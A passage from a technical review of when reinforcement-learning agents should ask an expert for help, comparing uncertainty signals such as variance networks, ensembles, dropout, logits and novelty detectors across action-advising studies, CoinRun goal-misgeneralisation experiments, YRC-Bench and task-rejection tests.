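Nuttall kept the RCMP rule but changed the source of the uncertainty. One DQN student used an ensemble of three or four networks, another used Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes through a separate network, and a third used a variance network. Each student could ask a DQN agent already trained on the task for advice up to 2,000 times. The tasks were CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander and Mountain Car.

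The table gives the area under the learning curve, averaged over 15 random seeds, with its standard error. Higher is better, and a student that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same level later.

| Task | Variance network | Ensemble | Dropout | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1,463 ± 27 | 1,254 ± 33 | 1,212 ± 19 | 1,166 ± 27 |
| Acrobot | −11,154 ± 240 | −12,857 ± 389 | −13,959 ± 257 | −15,176 ± 341 |
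| Mountain Car | −10,906 ± 108 | −10,818 ± 117 | −11,506 ± 134 | −11,712 ± 125 |
| LunarLander | 1,967 ± 950 | 1,992 ± 801 | 1,858 ± 517 | 1,135 ± 341 |

The variance network outperformed the ensemble by a statistically significant margin on CartPole and Acrobot, but their difference was not significant on the other two tasks. Dropout performed worst of the three methods on all four tasks.

On CartPole, the variance network also made the fewest requests, about 409 by episode 100, compared with 1,653 for the ensemble and 2,000 for dropout. On Acrobot, all three students had used up their advice budgets by episode 150, so making fewer requests can't explain the variance network's lead there. The ranking may also depend on the budget, since dropout appeared to be the best choice on CartPole when advice was very plentiful.

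### Why an estimate of randomness came first

This result is puzzling because a variance network is supposed to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. CartPole's physics are deterministic once an episode has begun, so an ideal aleatoric estimate would give the student little reason to ask.

The likeliest explanation is that the network's variance also contains its own prediction error. Nuttall trained it with the loss

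(y − m)² + w · [(y − m)²/v + ln v]

Here y is the usual DQN target, m and v are the predicted mean and variance, and w is a weight. For a given average squared error, the part in brackets is smallest when v equals that error. As with the critic, that error includes both the target's randomness and the error in m. If a state's target is always 20 and the network predicts 5, the best v is 225, even though the target isn't random. In effect, v predicts the size of the next temporal-difference error before the agent acts.

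*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) supports this reading. It analyses the same kind of loss and shows that when a large network fits every training point exactly, including the noise, the remaining gradient drives the predicted variance towards zero. The predicted variance therefore depends on what the network has failed to fit, whatever the reason.

The timing of the CartPole requests fits too. The variance network made 262 requests in the first 30 episodes and 147 in the next 70. The ensemble made about one request in the first 30 episodes and about 860 in the next 20. New networks output values near zero, so the ensemble members agree at first, even though perfect play from the start is worth about 127 with Nuttall's discount factor of 0.995. The first targets are a reward of 1 plus a next value near zero, so the squared error is near 1, above the CartPole threshold of 0.3. The variance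 between four outputs near zero is probably below that threshold.

But leaked error doesn't explain everything. In Mountain Car, the variance network's average uncertainty rose past the threshold at around episode 50 and stayed far above that of the other methods while the agent improved. Nuttall did not record prediction errors alongside the variances, which would have tested the explanation. The loss can also make errors persist. In the bracketed part, the correction to the mean is proportional to the error divided by v, so an error of 10 produces a correction a hundred times larger when v is 1 than when v is 100. Predictions then improve slowly in states that the network treats as noisy. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) traced training problems to this likelihood loss and reduced them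 by weighting each data point by a power of its predicted variance. Nuttall's plain squared-error term also counteracts the problem.

The small ensembles are a weaker explanation. By the formula for wide networks given earlier, a variance estimate from four networks has a relative standard deviation of about 82%. This would make requests erratic, but it wouldn't suppress them for 30 episodes. Adding more members wouldn't help if they all started near zero. Randomised prior functions might have helped, because they can make members disagree from the start.

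The amount of advice may matter as much as its timing. On CartPole, the dropout student had used all 2,000 of its requests by episode 25, and at episode 30 it scored 30, below the 49 of a student with no advice. The variance network's student scored 165 after 262 requests. A student that made as many requests at random might have done as well, but Nuttall included no such baseline. The variance network's extra loss could also have changed how its student learned, and Nuttall didn't test that student without advice. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar gap. Its agent asked for help when entropy was high and learned a block-stacking task better than an agent without advice, but this doesn't show that high-entropy moments were the right times to ask.

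### One threshold for three scales

Much of the variance network's lead comes from the choice of threshold. Nuttall's main comparison used one threshold per task for all three methods, although their uncertainty scores differed widely in size and trend. On CartPole, dropout's average variance kept rising after the agent had mastered the task and never fell below the threshold after episode 15.

Nuttall's remedy, the Reward Adaptive Query Threshold, uses ranks instead of raw values. The student asks the teacher for help when its current uncertainty is higher than a share q of its recent uncertainty scores. q starts at 0.75 and stays between 0.5 and 0.999. It rises by 0.05 when the latest return is at least as high as the recent average and falls by 0.05 otherwise. If the first three updates all raise q, it reaches 0.90, and the student then asks only when its uncertainty is in the top tenth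 of recent scores. On CartPole, the rule cut the number of requests made with dropout by a third.

With this threshold, the variance network had the highest average score on all four tasks, ahead of both the ensemble and dropout. But its lead over the ensemble shrank from 209 to 72 on CartPole and from 1,703 to 544 on Acrobot, and both of these smaller leads are less than two standard errors. The results are therefore modest evidence that a variance network is a better trigger for asking the teacher than an ensemble.

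The link to reward could be useful after training, because an agent would ask for help more often if its returns fell after a change in its environment. But it would have to observe its returns, and it would react only after a bad episode.

### Novelty of the state or novelty of the advice

An uncertainty score that falls as the student's values settle can also fall when those values settle on a poor policy. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) tested this in a grid with pits and a single reward at the goal. The teacher became available only after 25,000 of 100,000 steps. By then, students that relied on their own uncertainty or on the novelty of the state had low uncertainty or novelty scores nearly everywhere, and they failed to learn from the teacher.

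The researchers' alternative still uses random network distillation, whose novelty score falls in states its predictor has trained on, but it trains the predictor only on states where the teacher has given advice. A state the student has visited many times without asking therefore still counts as new. The student asks with probability n/η, capped at 1, where n is the novelty score and η is a constant. This student did learn from the late teacher. A deployed agent with the same score would not be misled by its own false confidence, but it would also ask about situations it handles perfectly if it had never received advice on them.

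Ilhan and colleagues then compared the triggers on the five MinAtar games, with the teacher present from the start. The table shows how much each trigger's final score differed, on average, from the score with early advising.

| Trigger | Budget of 50,000 | Budget of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +5.6% | +15.9% |
| Student's uncertainty | +9.7% | +12.1% |
| Novelty of the state | +17.0% | +10.8% |
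| Novelty of the advice | +20.3% | +17.1% |

At the larger budget, random requests gave better final scores than requests based on uncertainty. The researchers had tuned the thresholds for the smaller budget, and their uncertainty score came from learned noise in one network's weights, so the result doesn't directly apply to ensembles, but it shows that random requests can be a strong baseline. Too much advice also slowed learning, because the student collected too little experience of its own actions.

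Random advice failed in the grid at a budget of 5,000, where a student that switches between its own actions and the teacher's rarely reaches the goal. In the grid experiment by Da Silva and colleagues, the teacher instead took over when the student became uncertain and stayed in control until the end of the episode. The value of a request can depend partly on how long the help lasts.

### Reusing the answers

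A student can get more use out of a limited advice budget by learning to imitate the teacher. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate network on 10,000 advised states. When the student was about to explore, it could take this network's action instead if the variance across 100 dropout passes was below 0.01. In Pong, the final score was 13.4, compared with 6.7 for early advising without reuse and −2.8 for no advice.

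The experiment also compared the reused actions with the teacher's real choices. In states that the imitation had classed as familiar because its uncertainty was low, the two matched 85% of the time in Freeway, 68% in Pong and 54% in Enduro, a racing game. Some mismatches may be harmless, since two actions can be equally good, but the same uncertainty threshold clearly allowed more mismatches in some games than in others.

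*Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021) also used the imitation network to decide when to ask. The student asked when the network's uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of its uncertainty on advised states that it classified correctly. In four of five Atari games, this student outperformed an otherwise identical one that asked early, and in the fifth they tied. However, most of the margins were small, and there were only three runs per game.

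Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two effects separately, with ten runs per game. They estimated uncertainty with a second network that used dropout and was trained on the same data and targets as the student. The table shows scores averaged over all of training.

| Game | No advice | Early | Random | Uncertainty | Uncertainty and reuse |
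|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 770 | 819 | 833 | 820 | 822 |
| Freeway | 20.4 | 21.9 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| Pong | −7.1 | −3.6 | −4.2 | −4.1 | 2.1 |
| Q*bert | 1,463 | 780 | 1,232 | 874 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 2,382 | 3,740 | 2,762 | 3,739 | 4,047 |

Asking when uncertain worked about as well as asking early. It was clearly better than asking at random in Freeway and Seaquest but worse in Q*bert, where every kind of advice lowered the average. Most of the gain came from reusing advice. Basing the decision to ask on the student's uncertainty rather than the imitation network's made no significant difference.

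Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, retrieve past advice from similar situations. An encoder, trained beforehand to predict the teacher's actions, compresses the last 16 states into a list of numbers. If stored cases are similar enough, the student takes a vote among up to five of them or averages their actions. More similar encodings went with more similar teacher actions, with absolute rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. This is encouraging for the distance check that Plaut and colleagues proposed, which is safe only if nearby situations call for similar actions. However, the encoder was trained on the teacher's own behaviour in the same environment.

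Reusing advice sped up early learning in a simulated four-legged robot, but with a looser similarity threshold the student later failed to converge because it kept applying advice that was no longer appropriate. The student also remained sensitive to the errors of a teacher that was right only 90% of the time.

### From a student to a deployed agent

Faster learning is indirect evidence of how well a method defers. Researchers usually score the student with the teacher switched off, so the score measures what the student learned from earlier advice. When an agent defers, the help has to improve its current decision, even if the agent learns nothing from it. Advice during training can help by leading the student to a reward it would not have found alone, even if its next action would not have been a mistake.

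The environment also stays the same. A student soon revisits and learns from most of its unfamiliar states, which gives a variance network errors to learn from. In a state that appears only after training, the network's variance is an extrapolation, like a Q-value, and could be low. The success on CartPole therefore doesn't show that a variance network would detect a new obstacle or a change in gravity.

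The teacher is usually another network trained on the same task, or a program that follows the optimal policy. Either can answer instantly at any step. After a distribution shift, a teacher network might fail in the same states as the student, whereas a person might handle them but respond late because they need time to understand the situation.

During training, a system can also wait for the agent to fail before asking for help, which is often not possible in deployment. In *When and What to Teach* (2026), a language-model agent first attempts each web task alone, and the system considers requesting a teacher's demonstration only if the attempt fails. An observed failure is better evidence that the agent needs help than any uncertainty score, but a deployed agent has to ask before it fails if the failure would cause irreversible damage.

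## Simulated agents that ask for help after training

Researchers test deferral directly by training an agent, stopping its learning, usually changing its environment, and then letting it ask an expert for help. The expert is nearly always another program, so an experiment can include thousands of runs.

### A coin in an unexpected place

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used the game to test distribution shift. During training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, the coin is in a random place, and the trained agent often misses it and runs on to the wall. The agent is as skilful as before, but it pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This failure is known as goal misgeneralisation.

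Trinh and colleagues gave such an agent an expert to ask. They trained one PPO agent with the coin at the right-hand end and a second, which served as the expert, with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose the first agent's action for one time step. In each run, the agent earned 10 if it got the coin and 0 otherwise, and each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

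The first triggers came from the agent's own action probabilities. The agent asked when one of these four numbers was low:

- the probability of its most likely action;
- the highest logit;
- the probability of the action it had sampled;
- the logit of that action.

A fifth trigger was high entropy. All five gave a higher return than an agent got without help, even at low request rates, with no significant difference among them. But asking at random at the same rate gave a significantly higher return than any of them.

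Moving the coin does not seem to have made the agent more uncertain overall, which may help explain what went wrong. A threshold that would have flagged 20% of steps in training flagged close to 20% after the move, and the same was true at other percentiles. Greater uncertainty would have raised these shares. The match is only rough evidence, because the expert's actions affect which states the agent visits, but it suggests that an AUROC computed over all steps would have been close to 0.5.

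The requests also came too late. The agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin was in view. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent notices at the wall that the level has not ended as expected. A simpler explanation is that touching the coin ended every successful training run, so the agent had little experience of standing at the wall while the level continued, and it reached that unfamiliar situation only by passing the coin.

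An agent that asks at random asks throughout the level, including near the coin. If it spends ten steps within reach of the coin and asks at a rate of 10%, it asks at least once during those steps in 65% of runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while an agent that asks only at the wall never does. Trinh and colleagues also suspect that early guidance explains why the random baseline performs well.

### A novelty detector as the trigger

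They next tried Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), a novelty detector that works separately from the policy. It trains a network φ to map familiar inputs as close as possible to a fixed centre c. The score of a new input x is its distance from c, ‖φ(x) − c‖, and the agent asks for help when this score exceeds a threshold.

One version of the detector received the raw image, and another the PPO agent's features, the numbers in the last hidden layer before the action probabilities. With raw images, Deep SVDD barely outperformed the action-based triggers. The coin may be too small. A 4-by-4-pixel coin would cover 0.4% of a 64-by-64 image, while backgrounds and monsters also differ between levels.

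Deep SVDD on the features did clearly better than the action-based triggers and roughly tied with random requests. Its requests were spread over the whole level, like random ones, and the researchers found no correlation between the requests and the appearance of the coin. Its advantage over the action-based triggers is therefore weak evidence that it detected the relevant change.

To find out how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two helpers on the test levels themselves. At each step, a helper chose whether the agent or the expert should act. Both helpers far outperformed every other trigger and also beat the expert playing alone, so good timing made a large difference in this game. The table shows how often each helper chose the expert.

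| Helper's input | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| PPO agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper with raw images used the coin to decide when to ask. The helper with the agent's features asked more than twice as often when the coin was absent, and its requests clustered near ledges. Many training levels had the coin on a ledge, so calling the expert at ledges worked well without information about the coin.

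Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features do not represent the coin. In training, going right earned the same reward as getting the coin, so the network did not need to distinguish them. If it discarded information about the coin, moving the coin can't directly raise the entropy, the Deep SVDD score on the features or the disagreement between output heads that share those features. The evidence is indirect, though, because a helper might also ignore information that is present but hard to use. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to predict from the features whether the coin is in view.

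They also argue that PPO fails to represent parts of the world that don't immediately affect reward, and that a strategy for asking for help must suit the training algorithm. The experiment included only PPO, so it can't establish the second point. The training data seem to matter at least as much. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. That small amount of variety was enough to make the coin worth representing. Engineers could add such variety if they knew it was missing, but deferral is meant for cases nobody foresaw.

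### One question about the goal

An agent can also ask what goal it should pursue. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this in *CoinRun* with ACE, a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. After the coin was moved, their standard agent got it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A policy that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, so most of the standard agent's successes were probably accidental.

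The ACE agent first collected unlabelled images from 50 levels with moved coins. The method used these and its training data to construct two reward functions that both fitted the training levels. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin. The agent could then show a person a typical high-scoring image for each and ask which was correct. After that single answer and 100,000 further steps of training on the chosen reward, it got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that received no answer and maximised the average of the two rewards got the coin in 65.42%, so the answer raised the success rate by about six percentage points.

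The two reward functions resemble an ensemble whose members are made to differ. Members of an ordinary ensemble are not trained to differ, so they may all learn to "go right". But ACE needs time to explore and retrain in the new environment, and an agent facing an immediate hazard does not have that time. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it in detail.

### Disagreement between critics

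The CoinRun help study did not include an ensemble, but an earlier experiment used one in a simplified version of the game. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, removed every obstacle except lava and kept the coin on the right. The shift came from new levels. They trained five PPO agents on the same small set of levels, then took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the five critics' value estimates. The score for requesting help was

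U = αμ + βσ

with α and β as adjustable weights. The researchers tested how well U predicted a fall into the lava on 1,000 new levels.

For agents trained on only ten levels, adding σ to the score improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, and less for agents trained on 25 levels. This is evidence that disagreement between PPO critics contains useful information when training data are scarce.

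The signal worked best when it was too late for help to prevent the failure. An agent that jumps badly in CoinRun falls into the lava a few steps later and can do nothing in mid-air to prevent it, so a warning one step before the fall comes after the mistake that caused it. Kenton and colleagues measured only the predictions and did not let an expert act on them, so a good score in their test would not guarantee that asking for help would prevent any failures.

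Averaging the agents' choices did not significantly reduce falls in CoinRun either. It had worked in a five-by-five gridworld, where a single step led into the lava and actions were chosen using the average Q-values of nine DQN networks. Averaging can therefore be useful when an error has immediate consequences and much less useful when they come later.

### Nineteen environments

Danesh and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun findings hold more widely. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), covers 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. After training, the mazes become larger, the games become harder, and the robot's objects change shape and colour. The experts are PPO agents trained on the new conditions in the mazes and games, and hand-written programs in the robot-arm tasks.

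A designer faces an awkward problem in such a setting. The threshold for asking should suit the new conditions and the expert, but neither is available before deployment. Danesh and colleagues solve this by staging a rehearsal in the training environment with the roles moved down a level:

1. Train a weakened agent, for instance with half the usual amount of PPO training. It plays the part of the agent that needs help.
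2. Let the fully trained agent play the expert, since it is good at the training tasks.
3. Try out each candidate rule for asking with this pair, and keep the one with the best score.

The weakened agent can earn at most half the full agent's return on the training tasks, and at most five times what the full agent earns on the test tasks. For example, if the full agent earns 10 in training and 3 in the test, a weakened agent that earns 4 in training qualifies. The rehearsal therefore requires some knowledge of how badly the agent will do after the change. The researchers excluded environments where they could not meet these conditions, so the 19 environments are all ones that allowed a reasonable rehearsal.

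The benchmark's score is the area under the curve of return against α, which sets the penalty for each step of help. The six values of α range from 1/6 to 1. In the earlier example, an expert earns 10 in 50 steps, so each step of help lowers the return by 0.2α. We now also assume that the agent alone earns 4 and that all runs last 50 steps.

| Rule | Score at α = 1/6 | Score at α = 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
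| Never ask | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Always ask | 8.33 | 0 | 3.47 |
| Ask on 20% of steps and earn 9 | 8.67 | 7 | 6.53 |

Never asking and always asking score almost the same, so a method has to time its requests well to stand out. But a rule with one threshold has to work for all six penalties, whereas a user who knew the penalty could choose a threshold to match it. To estimate the uncertainty in each area, the researchers ran 1,600 episodes at every penalty and repeatedly recalculated the area from random samples of 256 episodes.

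The study compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. Seven were helpers trained on the test conditions, which served as an upper limit. The other 16 consisted of five triggers based on the agent's logits, seven versions of Deep SVDD with different inputs, random requests at a tuned rate, and three fixed rules: always ask, never ask, and ask with probability 0.5.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. If the 16 ordinary methods were equally good and their wins were random, about two of them would still win three or more. The number of wins therefore gives almost no reason to prefer any one of them. Random requests at a tuned rate beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and the three fixed rules together came first in five.

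Danesh and colleagues then tested what limited performance. Choosing thresholds with full access to the test conditions helped in CoinRun and one other game but made little difference in most environments, so the rehearsal was usually good enough. Replacing the threshold rule with a helper trained on the test conditions brought large gains in ten environments. The researchers conclude that comparing one score with one threshold is too simple a rule. That is plausible, but the trained helpers had also learned from the expert and the new environment, so the comparison doesn't show how much their greater flexibility alone would achieve.

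*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) also found that a learned trigger performed better. In offline simulations of a robot exploring an area, a help-requesting policy trained by reinforcement learning with additional learning objectives outperformed a fixed threshold, a score-based rule and LinUCB, a standard algorithm that favours options with a high or uncertain payoff. The robot explored more ground and made more progress after each alert, by 0.9 to 2.9 standard deviations. This held whether the simulated interventions were modelled on experts or novices.

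### When the agent's own signals were enough

In 15 of the 19 environments, the YRC-Bench helpers trained on test conditions did better with raw observations than with only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This agrees with the CoinRun help study and extends its finding to other games and robot arms. The difference was smaller in the grid mazes, where an observation is a short symbolic description and the agent's features retain most of it.

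Simple triggers came close to the trained helpers in three environments. In a maze with a locked door that grew from five-by-five to eight-by-eight cells, asking when the highest logit was low matched the trained helpers. In a maze with a gap in a field of lava, a trigger based on the difference between the two highest action probabilities worked well, as did Deep SVDD on the agent's features and action probabilities. In Climber, a game about climbing upward, triggers based on logits were statistically indistinguishable from the trained helpers.

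Entropy and similar signals can therefore still be useful in some settings, despite their theoretical faults. A larger maze contains the same doors, keys and lava as a small one, and the agent's features still describe them. When the agent has to choose between several routes it has practised little, its action probabilities may be close together, which raises entropy, and the expert's advice may be valuable. When the coin has been moved, however, the agent strongly favours the wrong action, so entropy stays low even though it needs help.

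The robot-arm tasks were much harder for these triggers. The gap was smallest when packing pairs of objects into boxes, where the best ordinary method scored 0.73 and the worst trained helper scored 0.83. In the other four tasks, the worst trained helper led by 21% to 40%.

In YRC-Bench, triggers based on logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, but in the CoinRun help study Deep SVDD did better. One reason may be the kind of shift, since YRC-Bench's version of CoinRun becomes harder and does not isolate the position of the coin. Danesh and colleagues suggest that logits suffice when a shift mainly affects how the agent behaves rather than how the environment looks.

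The result may also be due to how the benchmark implemented Deep SVDD, which it used with default settings. In the main text, the agent correctly asks when an input is far from the centre, but the appendix describes a rule that asks when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold. If the code follows the appendix, the agent asked in the most familiar states, and the comparison is unfair to Deep SVDD.

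YRC-Bench's results are evidence against relying on a trained agent's logits or on one novelty detector. The benchmark does not include ensembles or posterior sampling, the methods that theory favours.

### Declining tasks the agent cannot do

Zanger and colleagues did test ensembles, in an experiment where the agent turns down tasks instead of calling an expert. Each task takes place in a grid room with four doors of different colours, and the agent has to open the door that matches the colour it is given. It then earns a reward, moves to a random place and continues until a fixed number of steps has passed.

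The agents learned only from recordings of a policy that was expert at most tasks but systematically failed at some, such as opening any door on the north wall. A DQN agent trained on these recordings tries to improve on the policy's behaviour, so at the north wall it plans actions whose results it has never observed.

At the start of a test episode, the agent rejects a fixed number of door colours with the highest uncertainty. It must then attempt one of the remaining tasks. The table gives the average return for three room sizes. The ensembles are bootstrapped DQN agents with randomised prior functions.

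| Method | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| Plain random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Random network distillation with a prior | 10.41 | 7.40 | 5.64 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

Every ensemble clearly beat random rejection, whereas the triggers in the CoinRun help study did not clearly beat random requests. Ensemble size mattered more in larger rooms. The ensemble of three achieved 63% of the large ensemble's gain over random rejection in rooms of size 5, but only 40% in rooms of size 10. UVU matched or slightly outperformed the ensemble of 35.

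Plain random network distillation failed because the first state looks familiar whether or not the agent can complete the task. The recordings contain most combinations of room and colour, including those in which the recorded policy failed. As in the earlier chain example, the agent lacks knowledge about a later step, in this case opening a door that is never opened in the data. The version with a prior, which counts local uncertainty even for actions without data, did far better, although it fell behind UVU in the larger rooms.

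Plain random network distillation did worse than random rejection. An uninformative score would have matched random rejection, so this one must have tended to reject tasks that the agent could do. The paper doesn't explain why, but a recorded policy that cannot open its door may stay in the same situation until the episode ends and produce many similar records, which could make the hardest tasks the most familiar.

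This is the best evidence so far that ensembles can identify decisions an agent should hand over. The test is still easier than deferral in two respects. The number of rejections was fixed, so the agent only had to rank four tasks in the same room and didn't need a threshold that worked across rooms. It also chose only once, at the start, and never had to judge when to take back control. The reported returns come from the best-performing policy during training, which probably makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would in use.

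### Planning for the worst plausible reward

An agent can also treat asking for help as one more action and choose it when every other action looks too risky. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) describes such an agent for a one-step task. The agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming the digit correctly and 0 otherwise. An eleventh action, asking for help, always earns 0.25.

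The researchers trained 2,000 separate networks to predict the reward of each action. The agent's policy then improves through a procedure called k-of-N:

1. Draw N reward networks at random.
2. Calculate how well the current policy would do under each of them.
3. Adjust the policy to do better under the k networks that give it the worst results.
4. Repeat with fresh networks, in this case 100 times.

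The agent plans for the average when k = N, and for nearly the worst case when k = 1 and N = 20. Suppose three networks predict that calling a picture a "7" will earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The average is 0.63, so an agent that plans for the average makes the guess. An agent that plans for the worst prediction expects 0, so it asks for help and takes the certain reward of 0.25. On a familiar digit, all three predictions would be close to 1 and neither agent would ask.

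Mohammedalamen and colleagues then showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters. The table shows how often it asked for help.

| Images | 1-of-20, planned for each image | 1-of-20, planned for all images together | Single network, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits | 2% | Almost never | Almost never |
| Clothing | 89% | 29% | About 2% |
| Letters | 68% | 6% | About 1% |

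Most of the letters the agent did not ask about, such as *o*, *s* and *z*, resemble digits. The results were much weaker when one plan had to cover all the images. A network that predicts a poor reward on one image may predict a good one on the next, so over thousands of images even the lowest of the networks' averages is close to the rest.

Caution makes the agent ask for help more often only if it has learned that help is reliable. In a version with noisy rewards and only 1% of the training images, planning for the worst no longer made the agent ask more often. The networks had not learned that the eleventh action, asking for help, always gives the same reward, so its reward seemed as uncertain as the reward for guessing. With 10% of the images, the effect returned and was stronger than with the full set. An agent may therefore fail to ask for help when it has very little experience.

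In another version, help was available only when the input included a signal saying so, and asking without the signal incurred a large penalty. When shown unfamiliar clothing, the cautious agents asked for help if it was available and otherwise chose labels that carried a small penalty if wrong. A fixed threshold on uncertainty would have triggered a request whether or not help was available.

The approach also worked in a small driving simulation without an expert. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, but in the test they also appeared on the road. Agents that planned for bad cases drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles than the others, which nearly always drove at full speed. But the method requires a known model of how states follow one another, a separate table entry for every state and an exact evaluation of the policy in each round. The researchers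 did not compare its requests for help with random requests.

### Asking when the outcome is unpredictable

Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, took the opposite approach and used the variance of the return as the trigger. Their method, HULA, works with Q-learning or DQN. Alongside the Q-value, it learns M(s, a), the average of the squared return. The target for M after one step is

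r² + 2γ · r · Q(s′, a′) + γ² · M(s′, a′)

which comes from squaring r plus γ times the rest of the return. The published equation leaves r out of the middle term, presumably by mistake. The variance is then M − Q². At state A, Q is 50 and M is 5,000, so the variance is 2,500. The agent asks when the variance reaches a threshold.

The researchers tested HULA in grid worlds with traps. In two of them, the floor was slippery, so the agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.45 and otherwise in a random one. In a third, the agent could see only the five-by-five cells around it, and some places looked identical. The maps stayed the same between training and testing, so these experiments test how the agent responds to chance and missing information, not to novelty.

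HULA's requests raised the return in all three worlds. Singi and colleagues compared HULA, which made no calls to the expert in training, with an agent that had learned to use the expert during training. Each version of that agent made about 70,000 training calls in the slippery worlds. HULA did about as well as the other agent in one slippery world, and did better in the partly hidden world with budgets of three to eight calls.

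Help was useful in both worlds because the expert removed the randomness that triggered the request. The expert's moves never slipped on the slippery floor, and the expert saw the whole map in the partly hidden world. The results therefore don't necessarily contradict the argument that nobody should ask for help at a coin flip. If the expert's moves had slipped as often as the agent's, the variance would have been just as high and the help much less useful. The study didn't compare these requests with random ones, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from good timing.

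In the other slippery world, a narrow passage between traps offered a shortcut. The agent that had trained with the expert headed for it because it would get help there. HULA's agent took the long way round because its Q-values were based on always acting alone. Any trigger added to an agent after training can get help with the plan the agent already has, but it can't make the agent choose a plan that is good only because help is available.

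### Ensembles and epistemic neural networks

Large ensembles require a lot of computation. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced an alternative that requires less, the epinet, a small addition to a conventional network that supplies the random input described earlier. A conventional network with an epinet outperformed ensembles of hundreds of networks at predicting several labels jointly.

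Joint predictions reveal epistemic uncertainty that single predictions don't. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either heads on both sides or tails on both sides, with equal probability. Each coin has a one-half probability of landing heads on the next flip. But the probability of two heads in a row is one quarter for the fair coin and one half for the other, because the other coin always lands the same way. A model that gets both joint probabilities right has distinguished randomness in the flips from uncertainty about the coin.

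This comparison tested only label prediction. It gives a reason to expect that an epinet could replace a large ensemble as a trigger for help, but good joint predictions of labels do not guarantee that an agent will ask at the right time in a task with delayed consequences.

### Why the results differ

Most of the studies changed the signal, the shift and the expert at the same time, so their results can differ without contradicting one another.

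| Study | Signal | What changed | Source of help | Compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues | PPO's action probabilities | Position of the coin | Agent trained on the new levels | Worse |
| Trinh and colleagues | Deep SVDD on PPO's features | Position of the coin | Agent trained on the new levels | About equal |
| Danesh and colleagues | Logits or Deep SVDD | Size, difficulty or appearance | Trained agent or written program | Mixed |
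| Zanger and colleagues | Ensembles of Q-networks, UVU | Agent's plan departs from its data | None, the agent gets another task | Much better |
| Mohammedalamen and colleagues | Ensemble of reward networks | Kind of image | Fixed reward for asking | Not tested |
| Singi and colleagues | Variance of the return | Nothing | Expert who avoids slips or sees the whole map | Not tested |

The table compares ensembles of Q-networks and PPO under different shifts, so it doesn't prove that the ensembles work and PPO does not. The ensembles' shift made disagreement likely, because their members had no data on the north doors and the doors affected the return. In CoinRun, moving right already predicted the reward from the coin, so several Q-networks trained on those levels might all learn to value moving right and agree as the agent runs past the coin. Randomised prior functions would help only if the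 fixed random networks responded strongly to the coin's few pixels. Testing an ensemble of value-based agents and an ensemble of PPO critics with the moved coin would separate the effect of the algorithm family from that of the shift.

The expert affects the random baseline as well as the trigger. In the CoinRun help study, the expert had trained on the new levels and could help somewhat at almost any step before the agent passed the coin, so asking at random worked well. The task-rejection experiment had no expert, and rejecting a task was useful only if the agent would have failed it. Random choices gain little under those conditions, so an informative signal can outperform them by a wider margin.

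Tests with simulated experts also hide the difficulty of frequent changes of control, which a program can handle more easily than a person can. Trinh and colleagues suggest longer periods of help for this reason. YRC-Bench applies the same fixed penalty to each step of help, however often control changes. If an agent asks at random on 20% of 500 steps, it hands over control about 80 times and takes it back as often, usually after a single step. If it asked for the same 100 steps in five blocks, it would need only five handovers. With a human expert, the random baseline should therefore ask in blocks as long as those of the method it is compared with.

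## Robots and driving: trials of uncertainty-triggered handover

Trials with robots and people come closer to real deferral than tests with simulated experts such as those in YRC-Bench, but many of them use imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning. The policy copies the actions in a set of demonstrations. It receives no reward and learns no Q-values, so disagreement within an ensemble can only be about which action to take, not about how well an action will turn out.

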